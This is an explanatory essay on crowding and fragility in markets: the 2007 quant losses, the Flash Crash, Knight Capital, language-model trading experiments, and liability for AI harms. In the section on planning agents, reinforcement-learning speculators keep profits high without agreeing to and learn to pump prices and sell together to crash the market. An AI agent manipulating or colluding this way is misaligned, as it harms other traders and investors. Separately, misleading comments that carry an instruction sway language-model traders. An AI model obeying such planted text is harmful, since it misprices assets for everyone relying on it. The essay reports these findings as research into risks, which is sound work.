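A market maker might offer to buy a stock at $99.99 and sell it at $100.01. It earns two cents a share each time one customer sells to it and another buys, but it can lose much more if the price falls while it holds the stock. An arbitrageur looks for the same thing at two prices, such as an index fund and a futures contract on that index, and buys the cheaper one while selling the other. A trend follower buys whatever has been rising and sells whatever has been falling.

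Trading strategies all depend on what other traders do. *Market force, ecology and evolution* (Farmer, 2002) treats strategies as species and maps which ones profit from which others. In this map, money flows from people who use the market for ordinary purposes to successful speculators.

*How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) simulated a market with one stock, one bond and three strategies. Value investors bought the stock when it was cheaper than their estimate of its worth, trend followers traded in the direction of recent price changes, and noise traders traded mostly at random. The wealth invested in each strategy acted as its population, which grew and shrank with the strategy's profits.

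The more wealth a strategy held, the lower its return, an effect called crowding. The three strategies were in balance when noise traders had about 43 percent of the wealth, value investors 34 percent and trend followers 23 percent. All three then earned about 2.05 percent a year, hardly more than the 2 percent from keeping the stock. If trend followers' share rose by one percentage point from there, their annual return fell by about 0.19 points. The same rise in their own share lowered value investors' return by 0.11 points and noise traders' by less than 0.01. The earlier calculations in which lean and hedged agents had fixed growth factors leave out crowding.

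Crowding should push the market toward the balance point, but luck kept pushing it away. Even after 200 simulated years, the strategies' shares were often more than 20 percent off. Investors can't correct this quickly because they can't tell skill from luck. The number of years needed to confirm that one strategy is better than another is roughly

(*s*/Δ*S*)²,

where Δ*S* is the difference between their Sharpe ratios (average return divided by its standard deviation) and *s* is the number of standard deviations of confidence required. An investor who wants two standard deviations needs 400 years to confirm a difference of 0.1. Selection may therefore be slow and unreliable even in a market that measures every result to the cent.

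The drift also caused bursts of instability. Prices were calm most of the time, but they swung most violently when value investors had suddenly lost wealth and trend followers were rich. Value investors steadied prices but also borrowed heavily, with a leverage limit of eight compared with one for the other strategies, which may be why their losses came more suddenly.

A developer who tests a strategy only on past prices will miss such effects, because past prices can't react to the new strategy. *Towards Evology* (2023) describes a larger simulation, of US mutual funds, that lets users test a strategy among others that respond to it.

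### August 2007: similar funds sell the same stocks

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds lost between 5 and 30 percent of their value, while the stock market as a whole moved normally until Thursday. The funds used computer models to buy hundreds of stocks and sell hundreds of others short, which means selling borrowed shares to profit if their price falls. The two sides were equal in size, so if the whole market rose or fell, gains on one side were supposed to offset losses on the other.

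Khandani and Lo (2007) could not see quantitative funds' holdings, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the type those funds used. Each day it bought stocks that had done worse than average the day before and shorted those that had done better. Before trading costs, its average daily return fell from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.57 percent in 1998 and 0.13 percent in 2007, as more money went into such funds and trading technology improved.

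Managers made up for the shrinking returns by borrowing. A fund that used the test strategy in 1998 with positions worth twice its capital would have needed positions worth almost nine times its capital to earn as much in 2007. Khandani and Lo describe this borrowing as an arms race. An agreement to borrow less is unlikely to last, because a manager who borrows more than the others will report better returns and attract investors.

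Khandani and Lo think the trouble began when one or more large funds sold quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. In a follow-up (2008), they used records of individual trades to estimate when the selling took place. They found signs of a brief sell-off on the morning of August 1 and a longer one on August 6, from the market's open until about 1 p.m. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Those funds then cut their own positions, causing further losses, and from August 8 some market makers appear to have withdrawn capital. On Friday, August 10, most of the price movements reversed.

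The table applies the test strategy's daily returns to funds that each had $100 on Tuesday morning.

| Fund | Thursday evening | Friday evening |
|---|---|---|
| Positions worth twice its capital, kept all week | $93 | $99 |
| Positions worth eight times its capital, kept all week | $75 | $93 |
| Positions worth eight times its capital, all sold on Thursday evening | $75 | $75 |

The funds had hedged against a fall in the market, but spreading their money over hundreds of stocks gave little protection when other funds were selling the same ones. Spare borrowing capacity was the useful reserve, because a fund that could keep its positions until Friday recovered most of its losses.

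Maximizing the logarithm of wealth would not have helped a manager who looked only at recent data. For small, frequent bets, Kelly's rule sets the position at roughly the average return divided by the variance. In 2006 the test strategy had an average daily return of 0.15 percent and a standard deviation of 0.52 percent, so a manager following the rule would have bought about $55 of stocks and sold $55 short per dollar of capital. The losses on Tuesday and Wednesday would have bankrupted the fund.

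A number of similar funds collapsed. A Goldman Sachs fund that had lost more than 30 percent in a week was saved by $3 billion of new money, much of it from Goldman itself. Khandani and Lo expected later sales of this kind to do less damage because managers now knew more about how crowded the strategy was. But funds could still gain by borrowing more than their rivals. Khandani and Lo stress that their account is tentative, since it rests on simulations and indirect evidence.

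Crowding can let lean and hedged agents coexist. Suppose the trading agents from the earlier calculations face a 10 percent chance of a shock per generation, and the lean agents' loss in a shock rises steadily with their share of the market, from nothing when they are very rare to 95 percent when they are alone. Lean agents then grow faster in the long run if they typically make up less than about 82 percent of the market when a shock comes. Above that share, hedged agents grow faster, so neither type drives out the other. But at 82 percent, a shock still destroys 78 percent of the lean agents, so the market can still be dangerous when the two types are in balance.

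### May 6, 2010: the Flash Crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US stock prices plunged and recovered in little more than half an hour. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the crash to the market for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 stock index. Each contract was then worth about $55,000. The sequence below comes from the regulators' joint report, as quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, and in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

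| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fall below 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level that morning, and the exchange halts trading for five seconds |
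| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds take place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

The selling program followed a fixed rule of trying to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This would have been cautious if high volume had meant that many people wanted to buy. But high-frequency traders, firms whose software trades many times a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. If trading had continued for a full minute at the pace of those 14 seconds, the program would have tried to sell about 21,000 contracts in the next minute.

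Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. They classed as intermediaries the accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions. The intermediaries' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the program was set to sell. Holding so few limited their losses, but most of the contracts had to go to other buyers, who appeared only at much lower prices.

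The seller was hedging too. According to CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, the sale protected part of a $75 billion portfolio against a worsening market. CME Group also said that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume, and less than 9 percent of the volume while the program ran. But the program was designed to stay near 9 percent, so we can't learn much from that figure about whether the sale was too large for the market. It is more informative to compare the 75,000 contracts with the 6,000 that intermediaries were willing to hold.

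Many of the extreme trades came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price falls to a set level. An order meant to limit a loss could sell a stock for a fraction of its value. The exchanges canceled the trades furthest from normal prices, and regulators later introduced trading halts for individual stocks. The intermediaries had less reason to change, since their small holdings had limited their risk. The US Treasury bond market had a similar episode in October 2014, except that prices shot up before falling back.

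### August 1, 2012: one server at Knight Capital

The third failure began inside a single company, Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed stocks. It lost more than $460 million because a technician had missed one of eight servers during a software update. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the details.

The servers ran a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. They still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. The 2012 update was supposed to replace Power Peg and reuse the setting that had activated it, but on the eighth server that setting still switched on Power Peg.

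When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which activated Power Peg on those too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others short.

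Knight had several precautions that didn't work. Its systems sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the program. At the morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit within a second. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically after large losses, so the company knew how to build such a control.

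Competition on cost is a poor explanation for these gaps. The SEC concluded that having someone double-check the installation could have prevented the failure. Even if the check prevented a $460 million loss only once in a thousand years, it would be worth up to $460,000 a year. Knight probably lacked this hedge because nobody had thought about the danger. The year before, it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake, but it fixed only that problem and did not review its other systems.

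Knight's failure also shows a danger of keeping old software, such as a stored AI model, in reserve. Power Peg became dangerous while unused because Knight changed the software around it.

Investors rescued Knight with $400 million within days, and in 2013 it merged with a competitor, GETCO. Knight also paid $12 million to settle charges in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to exchanges. Other firms received better or worse prices than usual that morning, but they did not have Knight's faulty software, so the shock stayed mostly with one company. In 2007, the shock spread between funds because they shared holdings.

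### The race for speed

Fast traders also compete to react first. Suppose the price of the E-mini jumps in Chicago. For a moment, market makers in New York are still offering an S&P 500 fund at the old price, and the first trader to reach them can buy it cheaply. Each market maker races to cancel its offer before that happens. In 2010 a private company completed a $300 million cable between the two cities, which shortened the round trip for data by about three thousandths of a second.

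Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race on the design of the market. They show that prices which move together over longer periods stop doing so over milliseconds, which constantly creates arbitrage opportunities. Between 2005 and 2011, competition shortened the typical opportunity from 97 milliseconds to 7 but left it about as profitable as before.

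Economists later counted the races using exchange records that include failed orders. In large London stocks, races occurred about once a minute per stock, usually lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and made up about a fifth of trading volume. They cost investors about 50 cents per $10,000 traded, which is small for a single trade but adds up over a whole market. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, notes that defenders of high-frequency trading credit it with making markets more efficient and easier to trade in, so a full assessment would weigh this cost against those claimed benefits.

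Such a race can also put cautious firms at a disadvantage. A firm whose safety check delays every order by ten millionths of a second would lose many of these races to a firm without one. If a rule requires every broker to run such checks, as the one Knight broke does, law-abiding firms can no longer gain an advantage by skipping them.

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, such as one every second. Traders who submit orders for the same auction would then compete on price, and being slightly faster would rarely matter. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim add that market makers would offer to trade larger amounts, which should make small flash crashes less likely. Most stock exchanges still trade continuously.

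### Safe firms in a fragile market

This record seems to show that competition produced trading firms with small holdings and quick exits, which keeps each firm safe but leaves too few buyers in a crash. The figures from 2010 fit the first half of that account. A 3 percent fall in the E-mini cost holders about $1,600 per contract, so the intermediaries would have lost at most about $10 million combined on 6,000 contracts, compared with more than $120 million on all 75,000.

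The evidence for quick exits is weaker. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and prices stayed the same during the crash. These traders even added slightly to their holdings as prices fell. They did not need to exit quickly because they had never held much. Slower market makers did change their behavior. Khandani and Lo found signs of an actual withdrawal in 2007, but they inferred it from simulated profits.

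It is also unclear whether selection produced the small holdings. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a theory by Huang and Wang in which market makers deliberately keep their holdings small. In this theory, each firm commits too little capital to absorb a large, sudden sale because standing ready to trade all day is expensive. Four days of trading records can't show whether firms with larger holdings had already gone out of business. That would take many years of records that include the firms that failed.

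A precaution that protects one firm can expose the rest of the market. If every market maker halves its maximum holdings, each halves its possible loss, but together they can absorb only half as much selling. Most of the resulting damage falls on whoever has to sell that day rather than on the firms.

The market offers some reward for larger reserves. In August 2007, simulated market makers that could hold their positions longer earned more, and the simple test strategy gained 5.9 percent on the Friday without extra borrowing. In August 2024, Japan's Nikkei stock index fell 12.4 percent in one day as investors who had borrowed yen rushed to cut their positions. It rose 10.2 percent the next day. But if keeping capital idle costs 4 percent a year, a firm needs a gain like the one in August 2007 about every 18 months to break even. Rebounds that large happen less often, and a firm can't be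 sure beforehand that prices will recover.

### What carries over to AI agents

Crowding should affect AI agents whenever they compete for the same limited thing. If many manufacturers' purchasing agents choose the same cheap supplier, its prices will rise and its spare capacity will disappear. If its factory then burns down, all those agents will turn to the same few alternatives at once, and a backup supplier that looked like a good hedge for one manufacturer may be unable to serve fifty. By contrast, a thousand agents that answer customers' questions for different companies hardly affect one another's results.

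Hidden overlap may be worse among AI agents. The hedge funds of 2007 kept their strategies secret but still ended up with similar holdings, partly because they studied the same historical data and used the same commercial risk software. Agents built on the same base model start with much more in common. But the model's developer can often see how many agents use it and for what, whereas nobody in 2007 could see all the funds' positions. AI companies could detect crowding earlier than the funds did if they looked for it and shared what they found.

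Other markets that use automated agents are unlikely to recover as quickly as the stock market did. Stock prices recovered in 2007 and 2010 because the companies were unharmed and buyers could see that the shares had become cheap. If many agents cancel orders for a component at once, the factory that makes it may close and lay off its workers, and placing the orders again the next day will not reopen it.

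Many AI agents also cannot protect themselves by holding few assets and quitting early. A market maker can usually sell what it owns and stop trading, but an agent that schedules a hospital's operations cannot stop without harming patients. It needs a reserve that keeps the work going, such as staff who can take over the scheduling.

The last difference is that developers may learn less from an AI agent's failures than trading firms did from Knight's. Knight discovered its mistake in less than an hour and bore most of the loss, so both the firm and its competitors had a strong reason to check their systems. An AI agent that gives bad medical or financial advice may do harm that nobody notices for years, and most of that harm may fall on people who had no part in choosing the agent.

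## Checking the answer against experiments with language-model traders

Researchers have begun to simulate markets in which language models and other learning agents trade. Most experiments so far have used a fixed population, in which the same agents trade from beginning to end. These experiments can show whether models take the same risks at the same time. To show which agents competition favors, an experiment must also include selection, so that successful agents become more numerous or control more money.

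### How similarly models trade

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between a stock's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers per scenario, removed the part of its trading that the price gap explained, and measured how closely the remainder matched across models.

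Pairs of more capable models matched more closely, but whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model, and it could not fall below 0.010 even if a market averaged the trades of any number of such models. By the formula for the effective number of agents, a very large crowd of them is equivalent to only about two independent traders.

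The remainder is not all error, because two models that both sell when analysts turn pessimistic count as correlated even if selling is right. Averaging five answers also removes random variation, so individual trades would match less closely than the averages do. The link with capability is based on 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, which is weaker evidence than 21 independent observations.

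Traders can also act alike by copying each other. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), two Federal Reserve economists, used three language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro) to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 financial professionals. Each trader received a private signal that was right 70 percent of the time and could see the price and all earlier trades. The professionals followed their own signal as theory recommends in 46 to 51 percent of decisions, and in about 20 percent they made the same trade regardless of their signal. The models followed their signal in 56 to 92 percent of decisions and disregarded it in at most 5 percent, always to trade against the crowd.

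But the models made very few rational decisions when the researchers relabeled the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad news. A confusing label like this could mislead many copies of a model at once, even if none of them imitates another. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, also describes an experiment in which models copied analyst ratings that appeared in their prompts. The survey notes that no one has tested whether independence or copying dominates in live markets.

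### Accurate and misleading information

Ross and colleagues then built a market with one stock, whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. In each run, some traders used a single language model, and the rest were noise traders. The language-model traders saw a roughly accurate estimate of the stock's value. The larger their share of the market, the more closely the price followed the true value.

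In a second version, every trader also read eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as when all were noise traders.

| Model | Shares ordered per dollar of mispricing, accurate information | Average pricing error, accurate information | Orders that moved the price toward the true value, misleading comments |
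|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (Flash in the last column) | 1.51 | $1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 | 42% |

With accurate information, the most aggressive trader kept prices closest to the true value. Someone who tested the models only under these conditions would prefer that trader, because large orders carried no penalty. This is a reason to distrust such a test, but it doesn't show that selection would favor aggression, because the researchers measured price accuracy, not the traders' profits. Three models are also too few to establish a general relationship.

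The comments included an instruction to use the lower estimate, so some of the damage may have come from traders following it. Either way, all the traders read the same comments, so each additional trader pushed the price further in the wrong direction, whereas random mistakes would have partly canceled out.

### Precautions that set each other off

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated AI advisers that manage ordinary investors' money in a market of 20 large US stocks. The advisers follow written rules and are not language models. Kohli assigned them to AI providers in proportion to actual use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5 percent of the chatbot market. Their opinions about stocks were equivalent to those of about 2.0 independent investors. This does not confirm Ross and colleagues' similar figure, because Kohli used their estimate of the correlation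 between models as an input.

As a precaution, half of the advisers reduce a client's stocks when volatility rises above a target, and 30 percent halve them when the account has fallen 15 percent from its peak. The advisers check every account daily and trade immediately. When they manage 5 percent of the market, their trading lowers prices by at least 1.4 percent in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods. This is 1.8 times the figure for conventional automated advisers that have the same opinions but review each client once a month, on different days.

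Kohli tested several ways to reduce these losses:

| Change | Effect on the market-wide fall in the worst 1 percent of periods |
|---|---|
| Dividing clients equally among ten AI providers | No measurable change |
| Adding a large amount of random noise to each adviser's opinions | 12% larger |
| Spreading trades over five days | 24% smaller |
| Capping the advisers' total daily trading when it is unusually heavy | 35% smaller |
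| Giving advisers different volatility targets and loss thresholds | 52% smaller |
| Slower trades, the cap and different thresholds together | 63% smaller |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients, and its effect stayed between 59 and 70 percent under 14 alternative assumptions. Different settings helped most with the rules that react to volatility, while slower selling helped most with the rules that react to losses.

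These results seem to conflict with those of Ross and colleagues, who blame similar models for unstable markets. Much of the difference comes from what the agents can trade. In a market with one stock, a shared opinion leads everyone to buy or sell that stock. With 20 stocks, an adviser that likes one of them usually sells another to buy it. Shared opinions then concentrate money in the same few stocks but cause little selling of the market as a whole. Advisers sell across the market only if they share a reason to own less of everything, and the risk rules give them one.

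The two studies agree more closely about false information. When Kohli gave every provider the same false bad news, the market fell by about 1.2 percent no matter how many providers there were. When only one provider received the false news, the market fell by 1.05 percent if that provider served 80 percent of clients and by 0.19 percent if it served 10 percent. Having many providers therefore limits the damage from one provider's mistake, but not from a mistake they all make.

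Kohli's risk rules complicate the comparison of lean and hedged agents, because each rule protects a client but together they make the shock worse. When Kohli replayed the crash of 2020 with advisers managing 10 percent of the market, the advisers deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 with the combined changes. In a replay of 2008, they made the lowest point slightly less severe because they had sold early and bought back before it. The danger comes from hedges that require everyone to act at the same moment. A purchasing agent that always keeps a second supplier, or a fund that always holds spare cash, does not need to sell anything in a crisis.

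*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tests how many language-model traders it takes to cause a crash. After a headline, agents could sell their whole positions within one decision cycle. In tests with a live model, 200 agents crashed the simulated market in 9 of 10 runs, and 400 did so in all five. Staggering the decisions, so that each agent traded on its own cycle of 1 to 10 minutes, raised the number of agents needed for a crash. With staggered decisions, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 percent of runs, but 600 still crashed it in 97 percent. A crash also takes more agents in a deeper market.

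### Investors that learn from losses

Losses during training can make an agent more cautious than it needs to be. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares language models with agents trained by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and usually picks the action with the higher estimate.

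In their game, 30 of a fund's 50 investors decide whether to withdraw early. Withdrawing pays 1 for certain. Staying pays up to 2 if the fund succeeds, but less when many others withdraw, because the fund must sell assets at a loss to pay them. In one version, the fund succeeds with a known probability and otherwise pays nothing to those who stayed. Whatever the others do, withdrawing has the higher expected payoff if that probability is below 50 percent, and staying does if it is above about 77 percent. Between those values, the better choice depends on how many others withdraw.

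The Q-learning investors often withdrew even when the chance of success was above 77 percent, because a run of failures could make staying look worse than withdrawing. Each time an investor stays and the fund fails, the investor lowers its estimate of the payoff from staying by a tenth. Suppose the fund succeeds 80 percent of the time and everyone stays, so that staying pays 1.6 on average. Five failures in a row would reduce a correct estimate to 0.94, below the certain payoff from withdrawing. The chance that any given five rounds all end in failure is only 1 in 3,125, but training lasts 500,000 rounds. Once withdrawing looks better, the investor stays only in occasional random trials, which become rarer as training continues, so it may never learn that its estimate is too low.

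The language-model investors were separate copies of DeepSeek R1. They calculated expected payoffs from the written rules, and the possibility of a total loss hardly affected them. In the middle range, some copies stayed and others withdrew despite identical prompts, because they made different assumptions about what the others would do. When each copy instead received a slightly different private signal about the fund, the copies converged on the same decision rule.

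The Q-learning investors made a mistake if judged by expected payoff. Even if all 29 other active investors withdraw from a fund with an 80 percent chance of success, staying pays 1.05 on average. But each investor starts every round with one new share. If investors had to reinvest everything, the first failure would wipe out every lineage whose copies all stayed, while a lineage that always withdrew would survive. The game therefore cannot show which behavior selection would favor over many generations. The language models' prompts also included an instruction to maximize their return, which may partly explain their indifference to a total loss.

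### Hard bargaining and crowded choices

An agent can also fail by pushing too hard for a good price. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated economist Vernon Smith's 1962 experiment with language models in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each knew only their own limit price. Economic theory predicts six trades at $2.00, which would give the traders a combined profit of $7.50. In Smith's experiment, prices moved close to $2.00 over five rounds.

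The researchers ran ten markets each with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. By the fifth round, the markets with GPT-5.4 mini earned 91 percent of the available profit, about $6.80, while those with the larger GPT-5.4 earned 67 percent, about $5.00. The larger model's agents often improved their offers in one-cent steps and ran out of time before agreeing on a price, so an agent that insisted on a better deal could end up without a trade.

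All the traders in each market used the same model, so the experiment doesn't show which model would win in direct competition. A model that bargains hard might do well against agents that give in easily, but badly against copies of itself.

In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) mixed agents using Gemini 3.1 Pro with agents using the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In each round, eleven agents chose side A or side B, and those on the less popular side won a point while the others lost one. A single Pro agent scored 0.11 points per round more than the Flash-Lite agents on average. With two or three Pro agents, the advantage disappeared, and with six, the Pro agents scored 0.33 points less than the Flash-Lite agents. The Pro agents' choices had a correlation of about 0.24, whereas the Flash-Lite agents chose almost independently.

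The single Pro agent's advantage is uncertain because it rests on three runs with a standard error of 0.13. The loss with six agents appeared in both runs of that version. Giving every agent a private random number to help them make different choices reduced the correlation in two of three comparisons but did not restore the Pro agents' advantage.

The population in each run was fixed, but the results suggest that if agents switched to whichever model scored higher, Pro would spread until it made up about an eighth of the population and then stop. Lean and hedged agents might reach a similar balance in a crowded market, but nobody has measured how their payoffs change with their shares of the population.

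### Planning agents and trend followers

Skilled agents may also create the shocks that others need protection from. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that speculators trained by reinforcement learning could keep their profits high without communicating or agreeing to cooperate. Their newer work adds planning, so the speculators consider how a trade today will affect later prices.

In the result Goldstein (2026) describes, the speculators buy aggressively at the same time and push the price up. Trend followers then buy too, pushing the price higher still. The speculators then sell together, and the price crashes. They can also do the reverse, pushing the price down before buying. According to Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the agents discovered these strategies on their own in simulations where trend following was strong.

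The earlier calculations assumed that shocks come from outside the market and their frequency does not depend on who is trading. Here a maximizer that plans ahead decides when the crash comes and can sell before it. It may need little reserve, while the trend followers need a larger one. But if trend followers go bankrupt or change their strategy, the maximizer will have fewer traders to exploit. An experiment with a fixed population cannot show how long exploiting them would remain profitable.

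### Markets in which success spreads

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinEvo*, built one of the few simulated markets with real selection. It contains 20 types of traders, including fixed rules, neural networks that forecast prices, reinforcement-learning agents and language-model agents. If *x* is a strategy's share of the population, its change in a short period is

β*x*(V − V̄) + μ(*m* − *x*) + a random disturbance.

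Here V is the strategy's long-term value, estimated from its users' profits, V̄ is the population average, and β is the strength of selection. The second term represents traders who experiment or follow social influence. It moves the strategy's share toward a randomly drawn target *m* at rate μ.

When the researchers removed selection, the largest strategy had an average share of only 7 percent, compared with 34 percent in the full model. When they kept selection but removed experimentation, its share was 53 percent. The population was also less varied in a simulated rising market, where the largest strategy averaged 45 percent, than in a falling one, where it averaged 24 percent. But in a separate test with a sudden burst of bad news, the population became more concentrated, mainly in language-model agents.

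Those agents ranked well in both rising and falling markets, which Zou and colleagues attribute to the agents' ability to combine different kinds of information. But all the agents used GPT-4o-mini. So a market may appear to contain several successful language-model strategies when they all run on one base model and share its weaknesses.

The table shows results averaged over 128 simulated runs of one trading day in July 2025. The figures appear to be fractions of wealth, so a return of −0.54 would be a loss of 54 percent.

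| Strategy | Return | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|
| TimeMixer, a neural-network forecaster | 6.74 | 0.79 |
| Informer, a neural-network forecaster | 4.33 | 0.77 |
| Rule that buys when the price passes its recent high | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Conservative informed trader | −0.54 | 0.84 |
| Aggressive informed trader | −0.81 | 0.84 |
| Four language-model agents | −0.56 to −0.75 | 0.82 to 0.98 |

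The conservative trader lost less than the aggressive one, but this is not a comparison of hedged and lean agents, because both know the stock's true value and neither has a rule about keeping a reserve. The conservative trader waits for someone to accept its price, while the aggressive one trades immediately at the best price available.

If the figures are fractions, even the two most successful strategies lost more than three quarters of their value at some point in the day. A lender that closed accounts after a 75 percent fall would, on average, have removed every strategy in the results. Some figures are also hard to reconcile. For example, one language-model agent lost 69 percent of its money but had a strongly positive Sharpe ratio. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which traders would survive in a real market.

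Two features of the formula also make it unsuitable for comparing lean and hedged agents. First, strategies spread according to average profit, not compound growth, so the formula would favor the lean trading agent from the earlier example even when all copies share the risk. Second, experimentation keeps every strategy in use, so a hedge that loses popularity can always come back, whereas in a real market its developer may have discontinued it.

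*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a milder form of selection. Ten agents, which are copies of Llama 3.1 8B in most tests, bet on the answers to 50 questions. They keep their winnings, so accurate agents gradually gain influence over prices, but no agent is copied or replaced.

Each agent there spends a share of its wealth equal to its confidence minus the market price. If it is 80 percent confident in an answer priced at 60 cents per dollar of payout, it spends 20 percent of its wealth, whereas under Kelly's rule it would spend 50 percent. Because all the agents follow the same cautious rule, the market can select for accuracy but not for caution. The market in which Pilgrim and colleagues copied the prompts of profitable agents is similarly limited because it contained no rare shocks.

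### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments pits lean and hedged versions of the same language-model trader against each other under selection and rare shocks. A direct test could start with two agents that share a base model and differ only in their reserves. For example, one could invest all its capital while the other always kept a fifth in cash. Each agent's profits would pay for new copies of it, and bankrupt agents would leave the market permanently.

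The most important comparison would be between markets where a shock hits every agent at once and markets where each agent faces the same chance of a shock independently. If hedged agents won only in the markets with shared shocks, the result would support the explanation based on long-run growth rates. If they won in both, something else, such as crowding, would have to explain it. Researchers could check for crowding by running the same markets with prices that do not react to the agents' trades.

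They would also need a version that replaces agents at random, to measure how often one type takes over by luck. Other versions could test whether hedged agents last long enough to benefit from their reserves by varying the time between shocks and permanently removing any type whose share falls below 10 percent.

Such a test would have to run for perhaps 100 generations, because a lean lineage can easily be ahead after only a few. Each market should have at least 1,000 agents, so that independent losses average out. At one decision per agent per generation, a single market would need 100,000 model calls, about three times as many as Chong and colleagues made in their entire study.

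*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* measured how a model responds to different conditions, stored the responses in a table, and used the table to simulate large numbers of agents. It then checked some of the results with a live model, and the market crashed about as often. Because this method takes less computation than running a live model for every agent, it could make a long selection experiment practical, as long as researchers measured the agents' behavior in shocks as well as in quiet periods.

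The shocks in these experiments should be new to the models. Zou and colleagues used news from the falling market of 2022, and a language model may have learned from its training data how that episode ended. An agent that holds cash because it recognizes a past crash may not hold cash before a new one.

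## Making developers and users pay for rare losses: liability and insurance

A company may have good reason to choose a lean system if other people will suffer most of the damage when it fails. The law can change that choice by making the company pay for the damage afterward or buy insurance beforehand.

Suppose a company with $500 million in assets can run its chemical plants with either of two AI systems. The lean one saves $10 million a year by keeping smaller safety margins, but it adds a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident that does $5 billion of damage to the neighbors. The expected damage is $50 million a year, so the lean system costs society $40 million a year more than it saves. But the company can't lose more than it owns. Even if a court orders it to pay for everything, its expected loss is only 1 percent of $500 million, or $5 million a year. On average, the lean system leaves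 the company $5 million a year better off.

A company with more than $1 billion to lose would choose the hedged system, because a 1 percent chance of losing that much outweighs the saving. But it would have higher costs than its smaller rival in every year without an accident. Liability alone can therefore favor companies with little to lose, and a large company can limit its own losses in the same way by putting its plants in a subsidiary with few assets.

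### Four legal rules

Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if the victims prove that it failed to take reasonable care. One common test compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. The hedged system would have cost $10 million and prevented $50 million of expected harm, so choosing the lean one was negligent. But *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) notes that many legal scholars expect negligence to be infeasible to prove in most AI cases because the systems' decisions are opaque. If the victims have a 40 percent chance of winning, the company's expected cost is only $2 million a year.

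Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm its system causes even if the company was careful. Victims no longer have to prove negligence, but the company's expected cost still rises only to $5 million. Geistfeld also objects that strict liability would duplicate the insurance people already have against injury and raise total insurance costs, so it could hurt the people it is supposed to protect unless it makes them safer by enough to outweigh the added cost. In the chemical example it doesn't make them any safer, because the company still chooses the lean system.

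The law professor Gabriel Weil, writing in Noema, points out that a company facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care how much more harm it might do. He proposes that when a smaller accident reveals the risk of a disaster the company couldn't fully pay for, courts charge it for that risk by adding punitive damages to the victim's compensation. Suppose the lean system's weakness also has a 10 percent yearly chance of causing an accident that does $20 million of damage. The company's assets would leave $4.5 billion of the possible disaster's damage unpaid, an expected $45 million a year. Punitive damages of $450 million for each small accident would also come to an expected $45 million a year, and the company could just afford them.

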